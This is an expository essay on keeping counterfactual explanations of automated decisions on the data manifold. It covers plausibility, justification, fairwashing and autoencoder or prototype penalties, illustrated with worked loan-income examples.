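# Keeping Counterfactual Explanations on the Data Manifold

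## What a counterfactual explanation is, and when it leaves the data

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated decision about them to come out another way. Such explanations are part of explainable machine learning, the research on making the outputs of trained models understandable, and usually concern decisions about credit, hiring, bail and medical treatment. They are appealing partly because each one is a single altered record, so nobody has to describe the inside of the model, which can be a neural network with millions of parameters.

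The smallest change to a person's profile that alters the model's decision often produces a profile unlike any in the data. Many methods therefore search only for realistic profiles. Researchers disagree about whether they should, because unrealistic profiles may mislead the people who receive them, but restricting the search may produce explanations that reveal more about the data than about the model.

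Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a refused loan. The bank turned you down because your annual income was £30,000, and would have lent you the money if it had been £45,000. The system that makes such a decision is a classifier, or model, and it uses a list of features such as income, age and existing debt. The applicant's record at the time of the decision is called the factual. A counterfactual is an altered version of that record for which the classifier gives the desired outcome, a property called validity.

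Validity alone is easy to achieve. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, imagine an applicant, Alice, who would get her mortgage if she earned $10,000 more. Earning $50,000 more would also work, but the smaller figure is more useful to her. The second requirement is therefore proximity, meaning that the counterfactual should lie close to the factual. The closest counterfactual is the valid one at the smallest distance from the factual, whether or not it meets any other requirement.

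Wachter and colleagues were writing about a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation. They thought it gave no binding right, and offered counterfactuals as explanations firms could provide anyway. These were meant to help a person understand why the decision went as it did, find grounds for contesting it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. The last purpose is now called recourse.

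### The search for the closest counterfactual

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turn this round: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the data until the output fits the target. Their objective is

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the factual, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ the classifier's score for the candidate and $y'$ the score the person wants. The first term is a prediction loss, which is zero when the candidate gets exactly the target score and grows with the square of the gap. The second is the distance from the factual. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the first counts against the second. In practice the computer finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and searches again, until the score is near enough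 to the target. Because such a search can get stuck in a poor solution, the procedure runs from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

Distance needs some care, since a change of 1 means something quite different for income in pounds and for the number of loans. The proposed measure adds up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

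MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For five incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £80,000, the median is £30,000. The gaps from it are £10,000, £5,000, zero, £10,000 and £50,000, and their median, the MAD, is £10,000. The one high earner barely affects the MAD but raises the standard deviation to about £21,500. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features, which are easier to explain.

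Their own experiment showed that the choice of distance matters a good deal. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search assigned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 to race, which the dataset records only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced implausible grade-point averages instead: 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, on a scale that normally ends near 4.

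The weighted distance cured this. Grade averages now stayed where they were and the exam scores moved to believable values. For the two Black students the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the model's prediction depended on race, and so a possible ground for contesting it. (The reverse inference fails. A counterfactual that leaves race alone does not prove that race was irrelevant.)

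A sensible distance measure and limits on each feature's values remove the absurd values. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, call such limits domain-consistency. They list two stricter requirements from the literature: that the counterfactual be likely given the data as a whole, or that it be a real case or lie near a typical one. These stricter requirements exist because a record can be abnormal as a whole even when each of its values is normal.

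### Distribution, density and manifold

Each person's record can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. With two features, such as income and spending, the points can be plotted on a sheet of paper. With twenty features, nobody can picture the space, but distance works the same way. The data distribution describes where in this space people turn up and how often. Density is how crowded the space is around a particular point. It is high where small neighbourhoods contain many people and close to zero where they contain almost none.

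In most real datasets, the cases are concentrated in a small fraction of the space of possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and nearly every such list looks like television static. Very few look like handwritten digits, and those that do are connected, since one can slightly thicken a stroke or tilt a seven and still have a seven. Researchers call the region where real data lie the data manifold, and often picture it as a thin curved surface inside a much larger space. This is an idealisation, because real data have no sharp boundary. In practice, a point is off-manifold if it lies where real cases are absent or very rare.

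Nothing keeps the closest counterfactual on the data manifold. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) took an image of a handwritten nine and ran the Wachter search for a version that their classifier would classify as a seven. The result looked almost exactly like the original nine, but the classifier gave a very high probability to seven. The same thing happens in adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an input makes a model go wrong.

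Wachter and colleagues had connected counterfactuals to adversarial images, which they informally described as lying slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a close one. Verma and colleagues illustrate the choice with two paths out of the region of refusals, a short one that ends off the manifold and a longer one that stays on it.

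### The income example

For example, suppose a lender records income and monthly spending, both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) above it. The two are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the plotted points form an oval cloud, densest in the middle. Their correlation is 0.9, so people who earn more usually spend more, and the oval is long and narrow and runs along the diagonal.

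The classifier approves anyone whose income is at least 0.5 standard deviations above average, regardless of spending. The applicant is at (−1, −1), one standard deviation below average in both income and spending. If the average income were £40,000 and the standard deviation £10,000, this would be the person who earns £30,000 and needs £45,000.

The closest counterfactual is (0.5, −1). Income has to rise by 1.5, and changing spending would add distance without any benefit. The MAD weights make no difference here because both features have the same spread. Neither value is unusual on its own. About 31% of people earn 0.5 or more, and about 16% spend −1 or less, so limits on the individual features would not rule out this point.

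The combination, however, is unusual. People with an income of 0.5 spend 0.45 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so spending of −1 is 3.3 standard deviations below their average. Ordinary Euclidean distance does not reflect this. It places the counterfactual 1.12 from the centre of the population, closer than the applicant at 1.41.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the shape of the cloud. It measures how far a point lies from the centre in units of the cloud's own spread in that direction, so that a step across the narrow band counts for much more than a step along it. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, its square is

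$$D^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

For the counterfactual this gives

$$D^2=\frac{0.25+0.9+1}{0.19}\approx 11.3$$

and for the applicant only 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. With two jointly normal features, the share of people who lie at least as far out as a given point is $e^{-D^2/2}$. That comes to about 59% for the applicant and about 0.35% for the counterfactual, or one person in 290. The search started from an unremarkable person and ended with a very rare one.

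Whether that is a fault depends on how the counterfactual is used. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation with all other variables held constant, and they admit that their method treats the features as independent of one another. They defend this by saying that people can use a counterfactual to check their records for mistakes. If a clerk has typed in the wrong income, correcting it doesn't change spending, so (0.5, −1) is the right record to consider. The assumption is much weaker for somebody who plans to earn more and apply again, because people in this population who earn more also tend to spend more.

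### Plausibility, and why nobody can measure it exactly

Plausibility is the usual word for how well a counterfactual fits the distribution of real cases. Altmeyer and colleagues define it formally. Write $p(x\mid y^+)$ for the true distribution of people in the desired class $y^+$, for instance people who get the loan. A counterfactual $x'$ is plausible if

$$x' \sim p(x\mid y^+)$$

that is, if it could pass for a random draw from that group. Taken literally the condition excludes too little, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero and even (0.5, −1) could turn up in a random draw. What people mean is a likely draw, and so plausibility comes in degrees. Looking only at approved applicants barely changes the verdict on the income example: roughly 0.5% of them sit anywhere as thinly populated as the closest counterfactual.

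*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) keeps to the same idea, defining plausibility as being realistic under the distribution of favourable outcomes. *PAR* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, goes further and looks for the most probable feasible point in the distribution of accepted people. Plausibility is still an addition to the basic concept. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a counterfactual explanation with optional plausibility constraints, and under that definition an off-manifold counterfactual is as valid as any other.

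The distribution in the income example is known only because the example is invented. A real lender has a finite file of past applicants. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, so a file of 30,000 people lacks nearly all of them. A combination may be missing because no such people exist or just because none has applied yet. The file may also be unrepresentative, since it contains only people who chose to apply to that lender, and it becomes outdated. Every practical method therefore replaces the true distribution with an estimate, often from an auxiliary model, a second model that learns from the data what real cases look like. Any claim that a counterfactual is plausible is only as reliable as that estimate.

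### What plausibility does not mean

A profile can be plausible even if the person cannot reach it. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a United States visa to attend a conference. Many students with the same field, gender and academic record but a different country of birth may have received one. The counterfactual "born elsewhere" is therefore plausible, but the student cannot act on it.

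The missing property is called actionability, and it concerns which changes a person can make. People can change some features directly, such as a bank balance. Others change only as a consequence of something else, as a credit score does when someone pays their debts regularly, and some, such as birthplace, never change. A change can also be actionable but lead to a profile that the data hardly contain. For example, the applicant in the income example might get a large pay rise and go on living exactly as before, which is rare but possible.

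"Plausibility" has a different meaning in research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use it for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They warn against confusing the two. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it than with no account.

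A counterfactual can also be convincing without fitting the data. The point (0.5, −1) is off the manifold, even though the applicant it describes, who is well paid and spends very little, sounds believable and even like the ideal borrower.

"Faithfulness" is the most confusing term, because papers on counterfactuals use it for opposite things. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, use "counterfactual faithfulness" to mean plausibility, or fit to the data. A counterfactual is faithful in this sense if it is not a local outlier and is connected to regions where real, correctly classified cases are common.

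In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a 22-year-old without a degree. One tool suggests cutting her credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising her savings from $200 to $600. A second suggests raising her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and cutting her loans elsewhere from five to two. Only the first is faithful in their sense. They also use "proximity" to mean that a counterfactual is not an outlier, while nearly everyone else uses it to mean closeness to the factual.

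Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual "faithful" if it agrees with what the classifier has learned, even if the classifier has learned the data poorly. This definition is much closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's, and it is more useful because fit to the data already has a name. Under it, a faithful counterfactual can be very implausible if the classifier has learned an unrealistic profile of a creditworthy person.

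## The argument that unrealistic counterfactuals mislead

The argument that off-manifold counterfactuals mislead the people who receive them has four premises:

1. Where a classifier had no training data, its output is an artefact of the way it was built.
2. Closest counterfactuals often land in such places.
3. People who receive a counterfactual treat it as the reason for the decision, or as a goal.
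4. Relying on such a counterfactual goes wrong.

The evidence for them is uneven.

### What a classifier does where it has no data

Training teaches a classifier to handle the training cases well but constrains its outputs elsewhere very little, even though it has to return an answer for every possible input. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) uses this to explain adversarial examples. Real images lie on a thin manifold, there are only a few classes, and training images of different classes lie far apart. A search for a nearby input with a different label will therefore probably stop somewhere the training data never covered, where the label can't be trusted.

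The problem can also arise with far fewer inputs than the thousands of pixels in an image. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers on just two measurements from iris flowers, a standard teaching dataset. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other was a support vector classifier, which here drew smooth curved boundaries. Both classified 78% of the test flowers correctly. But the forest assigned a small square inside one class's region to another class, although the square contained no training flowers of that other class. The support vector classifier assigned a far corner of the plot to a class that had no flowers nearby.

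Laugel and colleagues accept that a classifier should generalise beyond its training data, but they object to basing explanations on those generalisations. An explanation based on no existing medical case is useless to a physician and possibly dangerous.

They propose that a counterfactual should be *justified*. Take a counterfactual $e$ and a training case $a$ that the classifier correctly puts in the same class. Then $a$ justifies $e$ if a continuous path joins them without ever crossing the decision boundary, the line or surface where the classifier's outcome changes. Formally, there must be a continuous function $h$ from the interval $[0,1]$ into the input space with

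$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1]$$

The classifier then presumably treats $e$ and $a$ alike for similar reasons. Nobody can check every point on a continuous path, so the practical test uses a chain of points $e_0=e, e_1, \dots, e_N=a$, each less than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the next and all with the same outcome. A counterfactual with such a chain is $\varepsilon$-justified. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the chain can jump over a strip of refusals and the test means little.

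A counterfactual can be justified without being plausible, though the two are easily confused. In the income example, the closest counterfactual, (0.5, −1), is far off the manifold but still justified. If income stays at 0.5 and spending rises from −1 to 0.45, where real applicants are common, the classifier approves every point on the way. The point (0.5, −10) is justified in the same way, although no population will ever contain that level of spending.

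Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals. Its decision boundary is flat, so a straight line from any approved point to any correctly approved applicant stays on the approved side, however far the point is from the data. They say the same of a classifier that copies the outcome of the most similar training case, because a straight line to that case never leaves the region with that outcome. Justification therefore detects isolated pockets of approval but doesn't measure distance from the data.

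A pocket can also lie among real cases, as the forest's small square did. In the workshop paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) therefore treat closeness to real data and connection to real data as separate requirements.

However, a model's output isn't necessarily wrong just because it had no training data in that region. Freiesleben points out that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He adds that models of structured records with few features often extrapolate better than image models, partly because background knowledge is easier to build into them. Approving somebody who earns well and spends little is a reasonable extrapolation even if the lender has never had such an applicant. So the premise is too strong. Nothing guarantees a sensible output in regions without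 data, but how bad the output is depends on the model.

### How often counterfactuals land there

To find out how common the pockets are, Laugel and colleagues designed a test called Local Risk Assessment, which examines the area around one person at a time. It finds the nearest training case that the classifier correctly puts in the other class, and draws a ball around the person that just reaches this case. The search can stop there because the case is itself a justified counterfactual. The test then scatters many random points through the ball, keeps those that get the other outcome, and links any two that are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between any scattered point and its nearest neighbour. Points linked to the training case, directly or through other points, are justified.

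The remaining clusters may still connect to a real case further out. The program extends the search in shells, each reaching to the next nearest real case, and fills every shell with new random points. A cluster that connects to a real case counts as justified, and one that stops growing before it does counts as an unjustified pocket. The test returns whether the ball contains any unjustified counterfactuals and what share of its counterfactuals are unjustified, which is called the risk.

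They ran the test on four datasets: iris, half-moons (an artificial pattern of two interlocking crescents), Boston house prices, and ProPublica's records of reoffending by criminal defendants. The classifier was a forest of 200 trees, and they added a support vector classifier for Boston. They then selected the instances with a risk of at least 25% and ran three existing methods on them. HCLS looks for the point with the highest probability of the other class within a set distance. Growing Spheres looks for the closest point in straight-line distance. LORE, which they modified for this test, looks for a point that changes as few features as possible.

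| Data and classifier | Instances with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average risk | Justified, HCLS | Justified, Growing Spheres | Justified, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston, support vector | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

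(The average risk for iris is probably a misprint for 5%. With a true average of 0.05%, none of the test flowers could have reached the 25% needed for the last three columns.)

Between 29% and 81% of instances had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, with the highest share in the recidivism data. But a method won't necessarily return one of them. Among the high-risk recidivism cases, at least a quarter of all nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, yet the three methods returned an unjustified one only 2% to 6% of the time, far less often than random picking would have. Across all the data, between 63% and 100% of the methods' counterfactuals were justified, even though the instances were chosen for their high risk of producing unjustified ones.

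Laugel and colleagues read the same figures as a failure of the methods, which is fair for iris, where about a third of the counterfactuals were unjustified. They also noticed that HCLS did slightly better than Growing Spheres, and attributed this to HCLS's search for confident predictions, which takes it further from the factual and past the pockets near the boundary. Apparently, a method can produce counterfactuals that are better connected to real data if it allows them to be somewhat further from the factual.

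Replacing the forest with a support vector classifier also made a large difference, cutting the share of Boston instances at risk from 63% to 29%. The test was designed for data with few features, and all the datasets had few, so the results don't show what happens with hundreds.

A counterfactual can also be off-manifold without being in a pocket. The workshop paper by Laugel and colleagues measures this by dividing the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of its class by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A value around 1 means the counterfactual is about as close to the real cases as they are to each other. For one iris flower, the Growing Spheres counterfactual scored 0.82 and the HCLS one scored 12.98. Over the whole test set, 86.7% of the HCLS counterfactuals scored 3 or less, and some of the others reached about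 14. With a support vector classifier deliberately tuned to produce small empty regions, 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no connection to real data.

Those percentages are less reliable than they sound because the sample is small. The iris dataset has 150 flowers and 70% of them went into training, so 17.8% is eight of the remaining 45. Together with the income example, the results show that closest counterfactuals can easily end up off the manifold. Whether this happens often depends on the classifier and dataset, so somebody has to check it each time.

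### What people do with a counterfactual

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) proposes searching for counterfactuals along densely populated paths. The researchers argue that people want counterfactuals mainly as instructions. In their view, a counterfactual tells a loan applicant what to do to get the loan, while other kinds of explanation tell them why the lender declined it. An unsuccessful life insurance applicant with a severe disability might then be advised to do more sport, and a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. The researchers call such explanations impractical and sometimes offensive.

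As in the income example, the counterfactual changes one feature a lot but leaves fixed the features that normally change with it. Few people with severe disabilities do a lot of sport, and few people in low-skilled work earn double the usual wage. Hardly anyone can follow such advice, so it is unactionable as well as implausible.

The cases are invented, though, and Poyiadzi and colleagues didn't test them on anyone. They even suppose that a customer would probably disregard a counterfactual that required being ten years younger. If so, the most absurd counterfactuals do the least harm because nobody acts on them, and the more worrying ones are those that look sensible, such as (0.5, −1).

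The premise that people read a counterfactual as the reason for a decision also creates a difficulty for realistic counterfactuals, because every change then looks like a cause. Freiesleben imagines two counterfactuals for a refused woman, identical except that the second also changes her gender to male. The model doesn't use gender, but someone who sees only the second will conclude that gender mattered. A method that accepts extra changes for the sake of realism runs this risk, which critics of plausibility emphasize.

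### What goes wrong

The most serious harm that Poyiadzi and colleagues describe is a loan the applicant can't repay. A man follows his counterfactual, reapplies and is approved. But he is now in a region where the classifier's prediction is highly uncertain, so there is a high risk that he will default. Their reasoning is that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary. Closest counterfactuals lie on that boundary more or less by definition.

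They give no figures on defaults. Sparse data make the risk unknown, not necessarily high. In the income example, it's hard to believe that a well-paid person with low spending is a worse borrower than the average applicant. A lender can also address part of the worry more simply, by asking for counterfactuals that the classifier approves with a comfortable margin, which doesn't require estimating the data distribution.

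Instability is another possible harm. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) imagine two refused applicants in similar financial positions. One learns that a slightly higher monthly income would have been enough, while the other needs a much higher income and several further changes. They regard this as unfair, and tested whether realistic counterfactuals reduce it. They added random noise to a record, computed counterfactuals for the original and noisy versions, and measured the distance between the two counterfactuals.

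Their plausible counterfactuals, which had to lie where the estimated density of the desired class was high enough, moved less in every comparison. On wine data the median distance fell from 9–10 to about 2 for all three classifiers. On breast cancer data it hardly changed, for example from 24.04 to 22.48 with softmax regression (logistic regression for any number of classes). On handwritten digits it fell by roughly 9% to 14%.

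The measure itself is questionable. For a linear classifier, Artelt and colleagues prove that adding noise of variance 1 to each of $d$ features gives an expected squared distance of $d-1$ between the closest counterfactual of the original input and that of the noisy input. The closest counterfactual is the point on the boundary directly opposite the input, so noise towards or away from the boundary doesn't change it, while noise in the other $d-1$ directions moves it by the same amount as the input.

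In the income example, suppose a clerk records the applicant's spending as −0.8 instead of −1. The counterfactual moves from (0.5, −1) to (0.5, −0.8), which the measure counts as instability, but the advice hasn't changed, because income has to rise by 1.5 in both cases. A method that gave everyone the same counterfactual would be stable but useless to most of them, as Laugel and colleagues observe about a similar measure. Plausible counterfactuals drawn towards the crowded part of the data will score well partly because they resemble one another. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that realistic counterfactuals give better advice.

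### Hiding discrimination off the manifold

A stronger reason for caution is that a dishonest model owner can exploit the regions without data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on the data manifold but whose explanations come close to the target. This is possible because real data fix how the output changes only along the manifold. Most directions lead off the manifold, and the owner can choose how the output changes in those directions.

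If the manifold has $d$ dimensions and the input space has $D$, the average squared gap between the faked explanation and its target is at most $d/D$ when explanation scores are scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5. If images of 784 pixels varied in only ten independent ways, this bound would be about 0.013. In experiments, Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers so that the explanation for any picture showed the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent.

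Their results concern explanations that score each feature's contribution to a decision: gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The results don't cover counterfactuals, but the credit example makes it easy to see what would happen to them.

A bank scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a comparable scale. The gradient is simply the list of weights, so it exposes the discrimination at once. The bank now adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income, and adds this term to the score:

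$$1000\,(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax})$$

The term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, and an explanation based on them makes the bank appear to decide almost entirely on income and tax.

Suppose the bank approves scores above zero and refuses a woman with an income of 1, whose score is −0.8. Under the altered classifier, she would get the loan if she paid just over 0.0008 less tax on the same income, so the closest counterfactual differs from her only by a trivial amount of tax. If the search may only consider people whose tax is exactly 40% of their income, the added term is zero. The closest counterfactual is then a man with the same income, so here restricting the search to realistic profiles reveals discrimination against real people that the unrestricted search hides.

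Anders and colleagues propose an equivalent repair for their own kinds of explanation, keeping only the part that points along the manifold. The original and altered classifiers then give the same explanation. The repair requires estimating the manifold's directions from data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a set of small colour photographs. They also tried training a classifier to defeat the repaired explanations and found this considerably harder, though they don't claim it is impossible.

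However, steering a search towards realistic profiles may not be enough to prevent manipulation. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) demonstrates successful attacks on the Wachter search, a version of it that changes few features, DiCE (which returns several different counterfactuals at once), and a method guided by prototypes (points that stand for typical members of a class). The prototype method was vulnerable even though it is supposed to pull counterfactuals towards real data. Restricting the search strictly to the manifold defeats the tax trick by ruling out every point the trick relies on, but a gentle pull towards typical cases doesn't guarantee this. The attacks were on neural networks, and whether they work on decision trees and similar models remained open.

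### The same model will judge the applicant

The best objection to the argument is that the same classifier will approve the applicant who reaches the unusual point. Its output there may have no basis in data, but it is the lender's real decision. Even Poyiadzi and colleagues accept that somebody who makes the proposed changes will get the loan. By this reasoning, the applicant in the income example who moves to (0.5, −1) has received correct advice and made the smallest possible change.

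I think the objection succeeds when the model stays the same and the applicant can meet the target. Meeting it is easy in the income example, where any income above 0.5 is enough and spending is irrelevant. It is much harder when the approvals lie in a narrow region, because someone who earns slightly more than the counterfactual required could be refused again. So for this purpose an unjustified counterfactual is worse than one that is merely unusual.

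The model is less certain to stay the same. People need months or years to change their finances, and lenders update their models. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) add that several models are often about equally accurate, which is called "predictive multiplicity", so the lender could have chosen a different one to begin with.

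Suppose the lender in the income example switches to a model that approves anyone whose income and spending average at least 0.49. Because the two features are so closely correlated, the old and new models agree on about 94% of people, and past data might not show which is better. But they can still disagree about profiles that nobody has, such as (0.5, −1). The applicant who followed the advice to move there now averages −0.25 and is refused, while someone who had moved to (0.5, 0.5) is approved by both models. A new model that counted spending against people would instead favour the low spender.

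Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. They compared two methods that look for the smallest change with one that stays near real cases by using a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained on the data. They generated counterfactuals for one model and checked whether other models of similar accuracy would also approve them. Some of these models were the same type as the first, while others were random forests in place of linear models or the reverse. The other models approved the autoencoder method's counterfactuals more often in every comparison except the move from a forest to a linear model on HELOC. Because the study tested only one method designed to stay near real cases, that method's other features may explain part of the result, but it is the most direct evidence that realism helps people who have to reapply.

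One of their examples shows why. A borrower had three payments 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late and four more than 90 days late. A smallest-change method that works only with linear models proposed reducing the 30-to-59-day count to two and *raising* the 60-to-89-day count to two. Each value is possible, but no lender would want to give that advice. Presumably the linear model had learned a weight with the wrong sign, which can happen when features are closely related. The counterfactual is justified in the sense of Laugel and colleagues, as every counterfactual for a linear model is, and the proposed changes would have altered the model's decision. But another model trained on the same borrowers could easily have the opposite sign for that weight. The autoencoder's counterfactual set all three counts to zero and left the income almost unchanged.

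That version also requires far more effort from the borrower. The realistic counterfactuals required larger changes on both datasets, which was inevitable because a search restricted to realistic points can never find a closer point than an unrestricted search. The extra effort helps protect the borrower against a change of model. It may be worthwhile for somebody who will need two years to clear their arrears, but an applicant who can reapply next week to the same lender with the same model gains nothing from it.

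## Autoencoder penalties and class prototypes

A lender who wants realistic counterfactuals can keep the Wachter search and add a penalty for candidates that don't resemble real cases. The penalty must be computable for any candidate, including profiles that nobody has ever had. Several methods compute it with an autoencoder.

### What reconstruction error measures

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. The encoder turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, its coordinates in the latent space, and the decoder turns those numbers back into a full-sized input. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt inputs match the originals as closely as possible. Since the latent space is too small to hold every possible input, the network has to rely on patterns that real cases share, and an input that breaks those patterns comes back altered.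 The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the input and the rebuilt version.

The simplest autoencoder for the income example keeps a single number. Income and spending usually rise and fall together, so the best number to keep is their average, and the decoder returns that average for both features. The closest counterfactual, (0.5, −1), has an average of −0.25 and comes back as (−0.25, −0.25). Each feature is off by 0.75, so the squared error is 1.125. The point (0.5, 0.5) comes back unchanged and has no error. The error averages 0.1 across the population, so the closest counterfactual's error is about eleven times the average.

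Suppose the search minimises the squared distance from the applicant plus a weighted multiple of this error, among approved points only. With a weight of 1, it returns (0.5, −0.5), and about 8% of people lie at least that far out, compared with 0.35% for the closest counterfactual. With a weight of 2, it returns (0.5, −0.25), and the share rises to 24%. As the weight grows, the answer approaches (0.5, 0.5). The required income stays the same because the classifier uses only income.

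However, a low error doesn't prove that an input is familiar. The same autoencoder rebuilds (5, 5) perfectly, although only about one person in 500,000 lies that far from the centre. It captures the relationship between income and spending but not how large either can be. A bigger latent space can make this problem worse. With two latent numbers instead of one, the autoencoder could copy every point exactly, so even (0.5, −1) would have no error. The latent space has to be large enough to reconstruct real cases but too small to reconstruct strange ones, and such a size may not exist.

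### The contrastive explanation method

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) added reconstruction error to a search for explanations of neural networks. These explanations cover what is absent from an input as well as what is present. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu, whereas sputum and chills would suggest pneumonia. Doctors call the missing symptoms pertinent negatives. In an image of a handwritten 3, a pertinent negative might be a missing short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5.

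A pertinent negative therefore gives a counterfactual that only adds things to the input. If $x$ is the factual, $\delta$ the change and $x'=x+\delta$ the result, the method minimises

$$c\,L_{\text{pred}}(x')+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{AE}(x')$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The prediction loss is the classifier's score for the original class minus its highest score for any other class. It becomes negative once the outcome changes, and a preset floor, $-\kappa$, stops the search from chasing ever more confident predictions. The next two terms are the sum of the absolute changes, which favours altering few features, and the squared distance. The last is the reconstruction error, and $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

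Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on three datasets but used the autoencoder only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They had too few brain scans to train one, given how many measurements each scan contains. They thought one was unnecessary for a company's purchase invoices because every combination of allowed values seemed reasonable. Many lenders with small datasets will also have too little data to train an autoencoder. Assuming that every combination of allowed values is reasonable is riskier, as the point (0.5, −1) shows.

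### Adding a prototype

An autoencoder trained on data from every class doesn't measure whether a candidate resembles the target class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, imagine a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms pushes the valuation over that threshold, and the altered house is still fairly close to houses in general, but its floor area and other features still resemble those of a cheaper house. They show the same problem with a handwritten 5 that the search altered until the classifier labelled it a 3. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the altered image was clearly a 5.

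Their remedy is a fifth term, which pulls the candidate towards a prototype of the desired class:

$$c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2+\theta\,\lVert \mathrm{ENC}(x')-\mathrm{proto}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathrm{ENC}$ is the encoder and $\theta$ the weight on the pull. To find the prototype, the program first asks the classifier to label a sample of the training data, so a class contains whatever the classifier puts in it, mistakes included. It encodes every case, picks the $K$ members of each other class that lie closest to the factual in the latent space, and averages their coordinates:

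$$\mathrm{proto}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{ENC}(x_k^i)$$

If several classes would do, the search heads for the one with the nearest prototype.

Without an encoder, the method uses k-d trees. A k-d tree sorts cases by splitting them on one feature at a time, which lets a program find close matches without checking every case. The method builds one tree per class and uses the $k$-th nearest case in it as the prototype, measuring distance in the original features. The prototype is therefore a real case instead of an average.

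The pull towards a prototype can move a counterfactual further than necessary, as the income example shows. Suppose the prototype is the average approved applicant, (1.14, 1.03), and the counterfactual minimises the squared distance from the applicant plus the weighted squared distance from the prototype. A weight of 1 gives (0.5, 0.01), which is sensible. A weight of 3 gives (0.61, 0.52), which would have the applicant raise their income more than the classifier requires. The reconstruction penalty did not do this, because it pulls towards the diagonal rather than a particular point on it.

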